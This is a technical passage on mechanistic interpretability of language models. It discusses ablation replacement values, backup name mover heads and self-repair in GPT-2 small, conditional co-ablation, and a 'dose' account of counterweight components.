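The maps failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new material is an important safeguard. Restricting the map to linear changes is another, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it. The theorem is much less of a concern for ordinary ablation of a head, because the researcher doesn't train a map.

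### What unnatural states can show

One response is to disregard any result that depends on a state the network never reaches in normal use. Claims about normal use, such as "GPT-2 small relies on this direction to choose between names", then rest only on states that occur in it. This also helps avoid mistaking spoofing, or the missingness bias of image classifiers, for the effect of losing a feature.

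But the rule excludes too much if applied strictly. We would miss that the unit that outputs (a − b)² compares a and b, because only an unnatural pair of values reveals this.

Neuroscientists have long drawn conclusions from unnatural states. If a surgeon applies a current to part of the brain and the patient's hand moves, that part can move the hand, even though no natural process supplies such a current. The experiment doesn't show that the same part starts ordinary hand movements. To show that, researchers also want recordings in which it becomes active before such movements, and evidence that damage to it impairs them.

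On this view, a mechanism includes what it would do under unusual settings. Tests that put the network in unnatural states can therefore still support claims about what it can do, such as how it behaves when a component fails or whether an attacker could trigger a dormant pathway. The same applies to steering, where developers change a model's activations to control its behaviour, because the altered activations are then part of the conditions the model operates under.

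A reasonable requirement for claims about normal use is that the same quantity both varies on natural inputs and affects the output. In the copying network, h₃ does both. The sum h₁ + h₂ passes only because one of its terms varies and the other affects the output.

This requirement depends on which quantities we treat as basic. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the toy copying network's coordinates, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They argue that this would complicate explanations, because different components do different kinds of work. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is therefore stronger than the case against the illusory direction in the toy network.

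## Experiments that remove several components together

Even a well-chosen replacement value doesn't help much if other components make up for the one removed. Wang and colleagues found this when they tested their account of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads with means, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

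They then looked for heads that directly affected the output after this ablation, and called the eight with the largest effects backup name mover heads. On normal runs, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how the two groups of heads depend on each other, using zero ablation and prompts from a single template. With nothing removed, the logit difference averaged 2.57 on these prompts.

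| Heads removed | Drops from removing each head alone, added up | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was roughly equal to that sum. A researcher who removed only one of the two groups would conclude that that group hardly mattered. About half of the logit difference remained even with all eleven heads removed, so these heads do not fully account for it.

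Wang and colleagues had proposed a test for circuits that leave out redundant parts. A circuit is *complete* if, whichever of its heads we remove, the rest of the circuit performs about as well as the full model does without the same heads. Suppose a model has two parts that can each do a task, and a researcher finds only one. Without that part, the circuit can't do the task but the model still can, so the circuit fails the test. Their 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets where the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

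### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that favours redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance when the model recalls a fact. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

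In their examples, resampling the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the right answer. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, also lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes can help the logit recover.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was erratic. For the same head, the amount made up could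 range from almost nothing on one token to more than the whole loss on another. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Perhaps 30 percent of the measured self-repair came from rescaling rather than from a substitute component. Removing a head's output usually shrank the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the model's output then amplified what remained.

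The amount of amplification depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation caused some amplification on 91 percent of these tokens, mean ablation on 99 percent and zero ablation on 100 percent. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Some of what researchers measure as self-repair is therefore a side effect of the value they insert.

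### Measuring how an effect grows

*Conditional co-ablation* is a way to find backups once a researcher already knows the main components. It measures the effect of ablating each candidate twice, first in the intact network and then with the main components already ablated. If S is the set of main components and u is a candidate, the score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ is the model's list of logits with nothing ablated, and the other subscripts name what the researcher has ablated. E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability, averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. A backup gets a positive score because its effect grows.

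*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that tests of single components in the intact network can miss a backup completely. Suppose the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is a push towards the right answer, q is 1 if the main components are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but has no effect on anything.

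While q is 1, the term (1 − q)b is 0, so changing b to zero, its mean or any other value has no effect. Changing n has no effect either. Since b and n also have the same activation and the same gradient, any score built from activations, gradients and ablation effects must be the same for both. If we remove the main components, q becomes 0 and b supplies the whole push. Ablating b then removes the push, while ablating n still has no effect.

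When q and b can only be 0 or 1, the expression in brackets equals max(q, b). This is the overdetermination circuit with both inputs on. Component b is redundant in the same way as the main components, and its activation is 1 throughout, even though the paper calls it "dormant".

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. The real backups in GPT-2 small are easier to spot. Researchers could find most of them in the intact model by looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, or for heads that attend to the correct name.

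### How well the method finds the backups

The main test measured how well conditional co-ablation ranks the eight known backup heads above the other heads. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Four of the top eight heads ranked by conditional co-ablation were known backups.

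Which heads were removed mattered more than how much their removal disturbed the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. The average score fell to about 0.40.

The test is biased toward the new method because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. To check this, the researchers compiled a second list of five weak name-moving heads using only measurements from the intact model. The new method scored 0.983 on this list, while ablating heads one at a time scored 0.444.

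The result also held under four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Ablating each head in the intact model | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random draw with the same mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The choice of replacement value changed the first column by up to 0.15 and the second by only 0.03. Subtracting one effect from the other probably cancels much of the harm that the replacement value itself causes, since both measurements use the same value.

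The evidence beyond these backups is weaker. Across twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed the main heads for copying repeated sequences along with ten more that the method selected. This always did more damage than removing the main heads along with ten random ones. But removing the main heads along with the next-strongest heads of the same type did at least as much damage in three of the eight models.

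### Freezing the backups

To test whether the backups are responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and *froze* the backups at their outputs from the original run.

This experiment has the form of the 2015 Halpern-Pearl test, which holds other variables only at their actual values. The candidate cause is the set of name mover outputs, the alternative value is zero, and the contingency holds the eight backups at their actual outputs. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and freezing the backups lowered it by a further 0.57, to about 1.72.

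The definition needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't. If the outcome is that the model prefers the right name, these averages don't show that the name movers caused it, because the model still prefers that name at an average logit difference of 1.72. If the outcome is instead a logit difference of at least 2, removing the name movers undoes it only when the backups are frozen. To complete the test, a researcher would have to run it on individual prompts and check that no smaller group of name movers is enough.

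In the circuit from the proof, b outputs 1 whether or not the main components are present. Freezing it at 1 therefore changes nothing, but conditional co-ablation still gives it a positive score. This means conditional co-ablation detects redundant components as well as those whose output changes when the main components are removed, while freezing detects only the second kind.

The eight backups account for less than half of the compensation. Removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of about 1.1. The other 133 heads gained slightly more, going from −0.77, when their combined contribution favored the wrong name, to +0.39. They include two that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, because they lower the logits of the names they attend to.

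### Putting every replacement on one axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They say the components that seem to compensate were already tied to the main component, and the ablation only releases them.

They start from two matched prompts with opposite answers. Suppose a component has the value a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint, (a + a′)/2, and let Δ be the contrast, a′ − a. As long as the two values differ, we can write any replacement value v as

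v = m − (λ/2)Δ

for exactly one number λ. Solving for it gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Ahmad and colleagues call λ the *dose*. The original value a has a dose of +1 and the partner's value a′ has a dose of −1. At the midpoint the dose is 0, and the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

Suppose the component has value 6 on the current prompt and 4 on its partner. Then m is 5, Δ is −2, and the formula simplifies to λ = v − 5.

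| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Paired input | 4 | −1 |
| Mean over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Random resample from the same prompts | 4 or 6 | −1 or +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

In this example, zero ablation moves the component past the partner's value, to a point five times as far from the midpoint as that value is. Random resampling either changes nothing or swaps in the opposite signal, so it never just removes the signal.

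The mean is neutral here only because it happens to equal the pair's midpoint. For another pair with values of 5.4 and 5.2, the same mean of 5 would be a dose of −3, because the two values are so close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of pairs. A researcher who uses one replacement method for a whole data set therefore gives different prompts very different doses.

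### The affine law

The main experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues called these neurons the *core*, set them to a range of doses, and measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and directions.

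They measured a direction's contribution by giving it the value it takes on the partner prompt and recording how far the preference for the right answer fell. They did this with the core held at the chosen dose on the current prompt and at the opposite dose on the partner. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is what the direction contributes from sources other than the core, and the slope γ is how strongly the core's signal affects the direction's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

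One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an *own* value of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. On the fitted line, its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73. On this account, the neuron is only working against the answer less strongly, but a researcher who saw the rise might conclude that it was compensating for the lost signal.

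Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions whose weights affect words such as "true" and "false".

To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line, because the test doses lie between the fitted ones. A curve with a squared term predicted the same points better, although it hardly changed the slopes. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the law doesn't apply to overshoots like the −5 in the table.

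### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Preemption occurs when a dormant backup switches on after the main component is removed. In standing opposition, a counterweight is already active. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the right answer's score and the counterweight always subtracts two thirds of that amount. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's −2, so the total falls by only 1, even though no backup has taken over. The ablation has correctly measured the main component's total effect, which was small because the component also triggered the counterweight.

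We can't distinguish these cases by freezing. If we hold the counterweight at −2 while removing the main component, the total falls by 3, so the main component passes the Halpern-Pearl test here too.

Two other measurements can distinguish a dormant backup from a component that opposes the main one. The first is the component's contribution in the intact network, which should be about zero for a dormant backup and negative for an opponent. The second is how that contribution changes as a researcher weakens the main component in small steps. A component that switches on would show no change at first, whereas one that always responds to the main component would change from the first step.

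By the first measurement, the eight backups in GPT-2 small are neither dormant nor opponents, taken as a group. They contribute +0.57 to the right answer before anyone removes anything. For the second, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time and measured the damage from then ablating a backup:

| Reduction in the name movers' outputs | Average damage from ablating a backup |
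|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| One quarter | 0.062 |
| Half | 0.076 |
| Three quarters | 0.090 |
| Complete | 0.104 |

The damage rises almost in a straight line, with no abrupt change to suggest that the backups switch on at some point. The backups seem to contribute alongside the name movers all along, and to contribute more as the name movers weaken. This supports the claim that the connection is always there, but not the claim that these heads normally make the right answer less likely.

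A negative slope doesn't establish opposition either. A head with an *own* value of 0.5 and a slope of −0.2 contributes 0.3 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone, so it helps throughout. A straight line also doesn't rule out preemption. In the preemption circuit, where b = 1 − a, gradually lowering a would raise b by the same amount, but the circuit still shows preemption because b is 0 in the intact model.

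Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed it, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. It is one of the negative name movers and fits the idea of standing opposition well. But the seven also included head 10.0, the third name mover, which counts as a counterweight because of its slope even though it promotes the right name in the intact model.

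The two papers disagree most clearly about head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable slope for the same head. They also say that their explanation would be refuted by a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model but becomes active after an ablation.

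Head 10.6 isn't yet that counterexample, because the experiments differ. One set the name movers to zero and recorded what the head wrote directly to the output. The other moved two name movers towards their values on a partner prompt and measured the total effect of changing head 10.6. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference run, all ten heads had reliable slopes. (The number of name movers removed probably isn't the reason. The third one is in the same layer as head 10.6, so it can't affect that head's output.)

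To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run both measurements on head 10.6 with the same prompts and doses, including several doses just below +1. If the head's contribution stayed flat at those doses and rose with larger reductions, the head would be a switch. If its contribution changed with the first small reduction, the connection would already have been active.

### When every patch works and no ablation does

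Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that a network can appear to repair itself when no component responds to any other. In his model, each component adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. A simple case has two components and two prompts:

| Run | First component | Second component | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
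| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Prompt B | −½ | −½ | −1 | B |
| Prompt B, first component patched from prompt A | 1 | −½ | ½ | A |
| Prompt B, first component set to zero | 0 | −½ | −½ | B |

The components are interchangeable, so patching either one changes the answer, but ablating either one doesn't. The second component's value was −½ throughout, so it didn't change to make up for the loss of the first.

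The results differ only because patching and ablation use different replacement values. Patching changes the score by 1½, the difference between the component's values on the two prompts. Ablation changes it by only ½, the component's distance from zero on prompt B. On the dose axis, the midpoint is ¼ and the contrast is 1½, so the patch has a dose of −1 and zero has a dose of +⅓. Ablation therefore moves the component only a third of the way from its original value to the patched one.

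Khemais proves that the effect of a patch doesn't in general limit the effect of an ablation, or vice versa, so either can be much larger than the other. He reports that in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, patching one site pushed the output past its value on the other prompt, but ablating the same site left most answers correct.

This is a good reason not to infer self-repair from a mismatch between patching and ablation, but it can't explain the results for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small. In Khemais's model, removing several components together changes the score by exactly the sum of their separate effects. Removing the eleven heads together did nearly twice that much damage, so the effect of some heads must depend on whether others are present. Rescaling of the residual stream can create such a dependence, but when *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scale fixed, the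 backups' effects still grew about 80 percent as much.
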